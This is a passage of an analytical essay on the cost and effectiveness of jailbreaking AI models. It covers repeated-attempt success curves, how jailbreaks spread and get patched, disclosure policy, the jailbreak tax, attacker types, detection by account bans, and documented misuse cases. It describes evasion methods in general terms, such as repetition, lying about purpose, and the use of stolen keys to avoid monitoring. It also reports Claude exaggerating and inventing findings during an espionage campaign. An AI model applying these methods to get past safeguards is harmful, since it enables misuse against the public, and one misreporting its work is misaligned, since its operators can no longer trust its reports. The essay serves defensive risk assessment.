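In the simplest version of a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of requests still unanswered by the same factor. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes this. To see why the factor might change, suppose that half of all requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance. The share still unanswered is 67% after 10 attempts at each request, 45% after 100, 18% after 1,000 and almost zero after 10,000.

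The model soon complies with the easy requests, but at first it refuses nearly all the hard ones. It complies with those too within a few thousand attempts. Real requests vary in difficulty, which can make the curve of success against number of attempts look like a power law over a short range.

Biroli ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests and measured the power-law exponent, which measures how fast the share of unanswered requests falls as attempts increase. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times as many attempts would leave 79% of the remaining requests unanswered, while an exponent of 2 would leave 1%. A developer who fitted a power law to a small test could therefore badly underestimate an attacker with a large budget.

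Other researchers had reported that the unanswered share eventually starts to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the limited number of test requests, since after enough attempts only the hardest one is left. Using a test with 100 attempts, a statistical model based on the spread of difficulty predicted the results at 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The best earlier method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one AI model and almost 2 on another.

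The experiments used open models with three to nine billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Most of the experiments also altered the request inside the model, which an outsider can't do with a hosted system. It is unknown whether the same curve holds for a hosted model with classifiers. Simple repetition may achieve very little there, since UK AISI found that random search failed entirely even against basic classifiers.

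Repetition helped more once an attack already worked. When UK AISI sent each question 50 times and kept the best answer, the average score rose from 68% to 80% on Anthropic's system and from 76% to 94% on GPT-5. However, the researchers had a marking scheme they could use to identify the best answer.

An attacker with no other way to check the answers has to read them or trust an automated judge. In Biroli's human audit on one of the models, only 14% of the answers that the main judge had flagged as harmful actually were, so a person would have to check about seven flagged answers to find a harmful one. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge helped the attacker pick the right prompt but not write better ones.

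### Developers can automate too

A developer can run the same kind of software against its own model before release, and it has advantages over an outsider. It doesn't risk having its accounts banned, it can see how its classifiers score each attempt, and it can spread the cost of the tools over every model it makes.

OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improved GPT-5.6's safeguards against them. For Astra, it ran new rounds of red-teaming with its latest internal automated attackers. OpenAI says Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol extends to longer tasks, but it hasn't published what the attackers found or how much compute they used.

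Finding weaknesses first is cheap for a company of this size. Suppose a system has 100 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and each $330 run finds one at random. If the developer does 100 runs and patches everything they find, about 37 weaknesses will remain, because many runs will find the same ones. To leave fewer than one on average, the developer would need about 460 runs, which would cost roughly $150,000.

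Some weaknesses are harder to find than others, and a developer's software may never find some of them. AISI's experts kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol despite OpenAI's automated testing, so the hours skilled people need to find a jailbreak still measure something that the software misses. A developer that relied only on its own tools would learn mostly about attackers with similar tools.

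## What does a jailbreak cost the second person who uses it?

AISI's expert needed ten minutes to break the earlier of the two systems because someone else had already published the vulnerability. A novice might have taken longer, but wouldn't have had to discover it.

The work needed to develop a jailbreak holds back other attackers only while its inventor keeps the jailbreak private. Once it spreads, others can use it without repeating that work until the model's developer patches the weakness.

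### Seven hours shared among a thousand people

If an expert spends seven hours developing a jailbreak and 1,000 people use it, the development time averages about 25 seconds per user. The second person spends none of that time, because the expert has already done the work. They only need to get hold of the jailbreak, learn to use it, and perhaps pay for it.

The number of people who benefit depends on how the jailbreak spreads and when the developer patches it. The table gives hypothetical figures for three ways a jailbreak might reach about 1,000 people in a month. With a steady trickle, about 33 new people get it every day. With word of mouth, the number of users starts at one and doubles every three days. With a public post, half of the 1,000 find it on the first day, half of the rest on the second, and so on.

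| Patch after | Steady trickle | Word of mouth | Public post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 1 | 500 |
| 7 days | 233 | 5 | 992 |
| 18 days | 600 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,000 |

Patching a jailbreak after a day instead of a month keeps it from nearly all of its would-be users if it spreads slowly, but from only half of them if someone has posted it publicly. The developer would have to patch a public jailbreak within hours to do much better.

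A quick patch also gives each user less time. With the steady trickle, people have had the jailbreak for an average of 15 days when a patch comes after a month, but only half a day when it comes after one day. The month-long delay gives thirty times as many people thirty times as long on average, so the total time available for misuse is 900 times as great. The extra time matters for a project that takes weeks, but much less for someone who needs a single answer, because they still have the answer after the patch.

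Sharing a jailbreak also makes the developer more likely to notice it. If each user has a 1% chance per day of alerting the developer, one person working alone has a 74% chance of going unnoticed for a month, while a hundred users have a 37% chance of going unnoticed for a single day. A small group that keeps its jailbreak private has to do the full seven hours of work itself, but may be able to use the jailbreak for much longer.

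### Other requests and other models

The second person usually wants something different from what the inventor asked for, so a jailbreak that works on only one request is of little use to them. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a bounty programme's scoring guide, bases 70% of a jailbreak's score on how widely it works: 25% on the share of companies affected, 15% on the share of models, and 30% on the share of subjects. The remaining 30% depends on the quality of the answers.

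Adapting a jailbreak to a different kind of task can take more work than creating it did. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the US think tank CNAS, AISI jailbroke Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend the attack to longer agent tasks. Anthropic said at the time that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so this one was presumably narrower. Someone who had obtained only the early version would still have needed days of skilled work to use it for those longer tasks.

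Some attacks also work on models from more than one company. IBTimes UK's *Adversarial Poetry* describes a November 2025 study in which one style of attack succeeded 62% of the time on average across 25 models.

If one company patches a jailbreak in a day and a competitor leaves it open, people can still use it on the competitor's model. For this reason, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that the ecosystem's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models people can access. Companies can reduce the problem by warning each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says its members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks under a confidential agreement, though it doesn't say how many or how quickly.

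### How quickly developers patch

A developer can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for the model to study and mitigate jailbreaks, even though this hurts it with customers. Anthropic is also forming a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity.

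The Fable 5 episode is a rare case with a public timeline. Within 18 days of the export controls, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That timing may not be typical, because few patches get so much attention and Anthropic may have finished the classifier well before the government let it relaunch the model. The model was offline, so nobody could use the jailbreak in the meantime. If Anthropic had left it running, 64 people could have gotten the jailbreak within 18 days in the word-of-mouth example, and 600 in the steady one.

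The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If every patch has a similar effect, a developer can't keep adding patches without making the product noticeably worse.

How much work the second user has to do also depends on whether a patch blocks one prompt or a whole class of them. When Zhu and colleagues ran UK AISI's automated attack against Anthropic's classifiers, a single run produced 135 versions of the jailbreak. A patch that recognised only the exact wording of one version would not block the other 134.

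*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few examples. The researchers gave the defence one successful example of each of six published kinds of jailbreak. A language model then generated about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at other harmful requests, and the researchers trained an input classifier on the results.

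The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same kinds, and by a factor of more than 15 for altered versions that the classifier hadn't seen. Much of the improvement came from the imitations. Without them, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both groups, compared with 1.3% with the full set. The number of harmless requests the classifier blocked barely rose.

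If a jailbreak works 75% of the time, a 15-fold drop in its success rate would leave an altered version working 5% of the time. The second person would then need 20 attempts on average to get one answer, instead of 1.3.

These results may overstate how well rapid response would work against today's attackers. The experiment used older models and assumed that the developer could recognise a harmful answer after sending it. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep trying until something got past the new classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways around it, and that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause great harm. AISI's testers found new universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol after every round of fixes, so a skilled attacker can sometimes keep up with the patches.

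Someone who only has an old jailbreak is in a worse position. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from Anthropic's bounty programme and government red-teamers, and most don't get past the company's current classifiers. One of the exceptions evaded the classifier on 84% of harmful biology prompts for two of the three models tested. The study doesn't give the age of each jailbreak, so we can't use it to estimate how long one usually lasts.

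### Who should hear about a jailbreak?

Developers rely partly on outsiders to report jailbreaks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they often have no safe way to do so. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The table summarises the routes they found in August 2026.

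| Company | Route for outsiders | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty programme for weapons of mass destruction | Researcher must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Bounty programme for weapons of mass destruction | Researcher must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic | Separate channel for hacking with Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, no confidentiality agreement |
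| Google | Feedback button or legal complaint form | No guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI | Email address | No stated process |

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the SpaceXAI address, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Google says that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples, as the *Rapid Response* experiment found. Google has a point about the underlying weakness, which no company has eliminated. But a company can block a particular technique much sooner, though it has to hear about it first.

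The case for publishing jailbreaks is largely that publication makes them much harder for companies to ignore. Companies grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own products, often by rules that outsiders can't see, and have an incentive to understate it. They may even have a legal reason to ignore reports, since a record that they knew about a risk could later help someone sue them for negligence. A confidentiality agreement with one company may also stop a researcher from warning another whose model has the same weakness.

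However, publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it removes most of the work for everyone else. In the example above, 500 people would have it by the end of the first day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers shouldn't post powerful jailbreaks on social media. They want researchers to keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a limited waiting period. Before then, researchers could tell governments and other affected companies.

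For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify all affected companies at once and publish how long each took to fix the problem. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre.

Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, so a waiting period of a few months before publication might end before a full fix exists. But a patch to a hosted model protects every user immediately, whereas users have to install a software patch. That makes it safer to publish after a fix, as long as the same jailbreak doesn't work on other companies' models or on models with published weights, which nobody can patch remotely. Publishing a general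 description of the jailbreak would give the public most of the benefit without giving the second person a working prompt.

The Fable 5 dispute showed how badly the handling of a reported jailbreak can go without an agreed process. Anthropic complained that the government ordered the restrictions after giving it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, while officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". CNAS proposes that US agencies reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and decide what is safe to publish. The proposed severity rating would include "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

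The Frontier Model Forum's rating framework could at least make companies' grades comparable. But according to Tom's Hardware, the Forum is taking comments on it until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

### Is a jailbroken model still useful?

A person who receives a working jailbreak may still get poor answers from the model. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy a model loses when jailbroken.

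Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama models to refuse questions about maths or biology. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's existing safeguards. They also made versions about unicorns and other harmless subjects, to check that unusual wording wasn't causing the mistakes.

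The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that disappears, counting only the questions it answers after the jailbreak:

tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it is jailbroken, so a fall from 80% to 60% is a tax of 25%. Across eight attacks, it ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems, but the tax from one attack was 91%, which would leave it solving about 8%. An attack's success rate was a poor guide to the quality of its answers. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time, yet the tax reached 26%.

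Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger Llama models didn't pay a lower tax. Zhu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about newer models.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 8 | 28 |
| Models | Three sizes of Llama 3.1, and Claude 3.5 Haiku | Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 |
| Questions | Maths and biology | Biology and other science |
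| Loss of accuracy | Near 0% to 92%, depending on the attack | Average of 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting |
| Did stronger models lose less? | No | Yes |

The two results can both be right. Many of the jailbreaks in the 2026 study disguised the question, and weaker models often failed to decipher it. Stronger models deciphered it more often, so they lost less accuracy. In the 2025 study, some of the most damaging attacks used another model to rewrite the prompt. If the rewrite removed something important, even a very capable target couldn't recover it. This can't explain all of the loss, because the researchers also tried telling the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged.

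The 2026 study is probably the better guide to current models, because it tested more recent models and used many jailbreaks that experienced red-teamers had built to attack real safeguards. But all five models came from Anthropic, and the study used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones.

The loss also depends on what the second person wants. The average loss across all five models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and 12% on a set of biology questions that mostly tests recall. Someone looking for a fact would therefore lose less than someone who needs help solving a problem.

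A good jailbreak can avoid most of this loss in accuracy. UK AISI's automated attack reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only 2% at the highest reasoning setting, and the versions that best evaded the classifier reduced it no more than the others. With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at that setting still scored higher on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. An attacker might therefore do better with a jailbroken strong model than with a weaker one that answers freely.

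That advantage shrinks as freely available tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

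## Which attackers does the effort stop?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s expert spent seven hours on the harder of its two systems, which would cost about $1,050 at an assumed wage of $150 an hour. Almost any organisation and many individuals could pay that, but far fewer have the skill. AISI expects that a novice would take "far longer" to develop a similar attack, though it doesn't estimate how long. The same safeguard might therefore stop a novice completely but barely slow an expert.

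### Four attackers

The table gives rough assumptions about the resources available to four kinds of attacker. Skill means skill at jailbreaking, which a good biologist or hacker may not have.

| Attacker | Patience | Money | Skill | What detection would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious novice | An evening | A subscription | None | An account and a fright |
| Determined individual | Months | Personal savings | None at first | Arrest |
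| Organised criminal group | As long as it pays | Thousands of dollars or more | Can hire or buy it | Accounts, possibly arrest |
| State | Years | Almost unlimited | Has specialists | Exposure of an operation |

A curious novice will usually fail against a well-defended model. In Franco's tests, a single persuasive rewording worked on Claude Fable 5 about 0.4% of the time. At that rate, 50 independent attempts in an evening would have an 18% chance of producing at least one harmful answer, which might be something as minor as an insult. The novice would succeed much more often with a weaker model or a less protected subject, but probably has no plan to use the answer.

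Effort matters most for the determined individual, who wants to cause serious harm, needs many correct answers, and can't easily ask for help without the risk that someone will call the police. Having $1,050 doesn't get this person a jailbreak unless someone is selling one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that researchers without a well-paid, legitimate way to report jailbreaks may have an incentive to sell them on a black market. Even if jailbreaks were for sale, a buyer who knows nothing about them would have trouble telling a working one from a fraud.

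Some people can get help from sympathisers, so they need less skill and money than they would alone. DW reports that researchers at Moonshot, which works against online threats, saw extremists on messaging channels sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

For a criminal group, the cost of a jailbreak is small compared with the possible income. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking group that tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen in one intrusion. An expert's $1,050 is 0.07% of the lower figure. Even the $75,330 assumed earlier for building an automated attack and running it once would be about 5%. But a group that works for profit has little reason to spend even $1,050 if a model that is easier to jailbreak is good enough.

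A state can afford far more. Even if working without AISI's special access took 250 hours instead of five, as in the earlier calculation, the work would cost only $37,500. A state's main worry is probably secrecy, because using a hosted model means sending details of an operation to a company that keeps logs and may be based in a rival country.

### How many people give up

The effort a jailbreak takes can stop people who would have succeeded if they had kept going. Suppose finding a jailbreak takes *T* hours on average, and each hour of searching has the same chance of success. Someone who quits after *H* hours then has a 1 − e^(−*H*/*T*) chance of finding one. The table sets *T* at seven hours for an expert. For a novice, it uses two guesses, 20 times and 100 times as long.

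| Quits after | Expert (7 hours on average) | Novice (140 hours) | Novice (700 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 51% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| 40 hours | Over 99% | 25% | 5.6% |
| 500 hours | Nearly 100% | 97% | 51% |

On these assumptions, a safeguard that an expert can break in a day would still stop at least 96% of novices who try for an evening, but far fewer of those who keep trying for three months. Some real novices learn as they go, so their later hours should be more productive than their first. Others may never succeed, however long they try.

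If 100 novices each try for five hours, and each has a 3.5% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 97%. Whether one success is enough to matter depends on the type of harm. Stopping 96 or 97 of the novices prevents most of the damage if they all want to write scam emails, but three or four successes are far too many if they all want to start a pandemic.

A person who jailbreaks a model can still fail in the laboratory. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that lack of capability has historically limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of motivation has. This is a reason to take even imperfect safeguards seriously, because they restrict help with what most would-be attackers find hardest.

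### Detection as a second price

An attacker who spends many hours refining a jailbreak also sends many requests that the developer can see. If the developer bans the account, the attacker has to replace it, and if the developer calls the police, the attack may be over.

Suppose that monitoring leads to a ban after an average of 20 hours of attempts, and that the chance of a ban is the same in every hour. The probability of finding a jailbreak before the first ban is then 20/(20 + *T*). An attacker who keeps opening new accounts and loses no progress when banned will be banned an average of *T*/20 times before succeeding.

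| | Expert (7 hours on average) | Novice (140 hours) | Novice (700 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success before the first ban | 74% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Average number of bans before success | 0.35 | 7 | 35 |

Monitoring therefore makes the gap between experts and novices matter more. The expert will probably finish before anyone intervenes, but the novice probably won't.

If a new account costs $20, 35 bans cost $700, which is not much compared with 700 hours of work. The fear of being identified could be a stronger deterrent. According to *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (Washington Examiner, 2026), OpenAI says it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement. A report to the police could harm a lone individual planning a violent crime far more than the expense of replacing accounts, but it would do much less to a state whose operators are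 beyond the reach of foreign police.

Bans could also make automated attacks much more expensive. If Anthropic's classifiers had flagged half of the 660,000 queries in UK AISI's $330 attack, and Anthropic had banned an account after every 100 flags, the attack would have used up 3,300 accounts. At $20 each, the accounts would have cost $66,000, or 200 times as much as the queries.

Batch-level monitoring helps because an honest user rarely triggers many flags. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so a person who sends 1,000 ordinary requests in a month would trigger 0.5 flags on average. If false alarms were independent, about one in 6,000 of these users would trigger five or more flags in a month. An attacker testing jailbreaks could trigger five flags in a few minutes.

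False alarms aren't independent, though, because people like virologists and security engineers ask about dangerous subjects every day. By design, Fable 5's safety margin also blocks many harmless requests about hacking. A developer that banned everyone with five flags would lose many of the professionals who need the model most. A developer therefore has to set a higher threshold or have someone investigate, and either option gives an attacker more time.

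Like a patch, a ban can't take back an answer the attacker already has. Someone who receives a finished jailbreak may send very few suspicious requests before getting what they want.

Monitoring also relies on knowing who is using an account. The criminals Anthropic investigated often used access stolen from legitimate customers, which gave them computing power at the customers' expense and made the activity appear to come from the customers. In one case, an attacker used a victim's stolen key for roughly three weeks. A market for stolen access suggests that account controls probably do make criminals' work harder, but criminals would also pay for stolen keys simply to avoid large bills.

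An attacker who tries several companies' models leaves evidence with each company, but no one company sees all of it, so a person banned by one can look like a new customer to the next. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that the relevant information is scattered among AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers. She proposes a centre where officials and company representatives could combine it.

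### Choosing an easier model

The time it takes to jailbreak the best-defended model matters only if the attacker needs that model. An attacker can look for the cheapest route to enough capability, which might be a less protected model, a published model, a textbook or a person with the right training. If jailbreaking one model costs $10,000 and another model that can do the job costs $100, the attacker only has to spend $100, even if the first model becomes ten times harder to jailbreak.

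According to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others until they find a vulnerable one, attract the attention of security staff, or give up and do something less severe. The price of a jailbreak varies widely between models on the leaderboard, so the attacker has a good chance of finding a vulnerable one.

Strong safeguards can still help. Each refusal may lead the attacker to give up, and each model they try gives another company a chance to notice. A weaker model might also make mistakes that ruin the project. But an informed attacker may skip the strong models and start with the weakest one that is good enough.

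Models with published weights have almost no safeguards to get past, so the threat they pose depends on how much less capable they are than frontier closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform like frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

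AISI measured this in two ways. It gave the models 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically minded beginner to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. It also tested whether the models could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. One was a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

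| Open-weight model | Comparable closed model, narrow tasks | Gap | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek did worse on the long attack than a seven-month-old model that wasn't at the frontier, so its gap on that test was longer than the headline range of four to seven months. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. An attacker who wants the model to work alone for hours would care about both weaknesses.

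The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so none of these results show how a model would do against a well-protected company. The results can still be used to compare models, though AISI thinks it probably underestimated open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

Safeguards hardly affected the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking a few more times. The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of a long attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who chose an open model would also save the $1,050 for an expert.

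### What a delay is worth

If an open model catches up within half a year, a safeguard on a closed model can only delay attackers from getting a capability. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. During that time, people can put the capability to good use, governments can strengthen the rules, and society can become more resilient.

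The buffer is limited because developing a model of any given ability gets cheaper over time. As more companies can afford to build one, it becomes harder to make sure that they all protect it well. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models keep the capability from most people until many companies can build such a model.

Defenders against hacking can use the best closed models to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers have anything comparable. In *How Far Behind the Frontier*, AISI calls this a short window and repeats official advice that organisations should invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. Four months may be plenty for a company that installs updates every week, but a hospital with equipment it replaces every ten years would get much less from the delay.

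The value of the buffer also depends on how well the closed model's safeguards hold. If an expert can break them in seven hours, a state with such an expert gets the capability almost immediately, while a person without skill or skilled help may have to wait the full four to seven months. The delay is therefore longest for the attackers who are least able to do harm by other means.

Patient attackers are harder to stop because they can wait and because they give up less often. Someone planning to break into a company's network next year, for example, doesn't need to jailbreak this year's model.

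The gap may not stay this short. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open models again took four to seven months to catch up, they would match these two between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that its result doesn't predict this.

Early evidence came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't block exploit development. Only three months had passed since April, so the result is compatible with a gap of four months or a much longer one.

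These estimates apply only to hacking, and AISI says they can't be extended to other capabilities. In biology, an open model might trail by more or less. The same delay could be less useful there, since developing a new vaccine or protecting a building better generally takes longer than updating software.

### A state attacker in 2025

Documented cases show how attackers have responded to real safeguards. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes the Chinese state sponsored. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

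The operators got past Claude's refusals by lying about who they were and why they wanted help. Anthropic doesn't report how long that took, so we can't tell from this case whether seven hours is typical for such a group. The effort required didn't stop a well-funded attacker, though. The group may not have needed anything as powerful as a universal jailbreak, because much of what it asked for resembled ordinary security work.

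Automation then saved the operators a lot of work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a task for one to four hours, and a human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. But Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its claims. They had the skill to do this, which a novice might lack.

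The group's sustained use of Claude at scale exposed it, and over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts, warned the affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. By then the group had already broken into several targets. Because its exposure depended on large-scale use, the case provides little evidence about whether monitoring would catch someone who was still developing a jailbreak.

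### What later cyber cases add

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included suspected state groups, criminals and lone activists. One group, whose activity matches public reporting on the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations. Another group targeted about 50 and included two undergraduates at a Chinese university.

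Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its example is a French-speaking activist who targeted European political parties and media, and took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform. The activist ran the operation alone for a month on stolen access, and so overcame the shortages of money, computing power and labour that usually separate an individual from a group.

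The activist wasn't a novice, however. With Claude's help, they built custom tools and exploited a previously undocumented flaw. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) gives a clearer example of a low-skilled attacker, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. That case came before Anthropic strengthened its cyber safeguards in response to GTG-1002.

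Anthropic describes at length what the Russian and Chinese groups did with Claude but gives no figure for the effort they put into getting past its safeguards. They may have needed very little, because a request to write or test code can serve an attacker as well as a defender, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless to programmers.

The cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have heavier protection against hacking. Stronger safeguards may explain the difference, but Fable 5 had been available for only about two months of the period, apart from a few days in June, and access to Mythos was restricted. Attackers who were happy with Opus also had no reason to switch, and Anthropic can't count misuse it didn't detect.

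At least one criminal group wanted a better model than it had. The Russian-speaking group mentioned above attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, all of which failed. The group would have had little reason to go to such trouble if open models had been a perfect substitute. So the most capable models are worth extra effort to some attackers, and keeping those models out of reach denies them something they can't easily replace.

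Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied a larger set of cases, which can help check how much an attacker's own skill matters. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the attacker, the help Claude could provide and the possible damage. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

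Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This suggests that weak hackers can now attempt dangerous things, but it doesn't show that weak jailbreakers can get past strong safeguards, because the skill grade covered hacking in general. Claude assigned that grade based on each person's prompts and use of tools.

The accounts also can't show how many people the safeguards discouraged. Guru and colleagues chose only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so anyone who left after a few refusals is unlikely to be among them. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in risk. To measure deterrence, Anthropic would need to know how many people tried to misuse Claude and gave up, and what they did afterwards.

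### How Boko Haram acquired the skill

The best evidence on an organisation that started without the necessary skill comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram factions in north-east Nigeria. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with weapons, explosives and planning.

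The groups learned the skill from foreign trainers. Members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated visits by these trainers between 2023 and 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers brought laptops and taught the commanders how to write prompts and jailbreak models. When a model refused, the trained users could ask the trainers for more help.

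Both main factions also set up specialist units to use AI and advise commanders. Juelich told AFP that the factions had "really institutionalised" their use of AI (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). The units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms. Lower-ranking fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions up to someone who could.

This is strong evidence against treating a terrorist group as a collection of novices. If one trainer teaches 40 people, they all gain skills that might have taken the trainer hundreds of hours to acquire. A group with several accounts can also keep working after a ban that would stop an individual. The former members considered refusals manageable.

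However, the factions needed outside contacts, equipment, training and staff, any of which a lone attacker would have had difficulty arranging. The need for specialist units suggests that using the models well took some skill, though commanders may also have restricted access for security or to preserve their own authority. Juelich doesn't report how much of the work went into jailbreaks and how much into learning to use a computer.

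We also can't infer from her study how current safeguards would perform. The training took place between 2023 and 2025, and during that period AISI's expert needed only ten minutes to break one leading system with a public jailbreak. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but she didn't test the latest ones or measure how much AI improved the groups' abilities. The accounts come from former members, who may misremember or exaggerate some details.

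Some of the factions' questions were ordinary enough that a model might answer them without a jailbreak. Models don't always refuse plainly worrying questions either. ASIS reports that in tests by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused only 57% of prompts based on real terrorism cases. The other 43% needed no jailbreak, so the time needed to develop one was irrelevant.

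## How should a threat assessment use these figures?

A jailbreak time measures how long one tester took to break one system. To estimate risk, an assessor also has to know who would attack the system, how long they would keep trying, how much the model would help them and how much damage they would do.

A safety case can bring these together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case. In the first, the developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. Jailbreak times matter only to the second, in which the developer accepts that the model is capable enough to be dangerous and argues that the safeguards keep the risk low.

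### Who the safeguards are for

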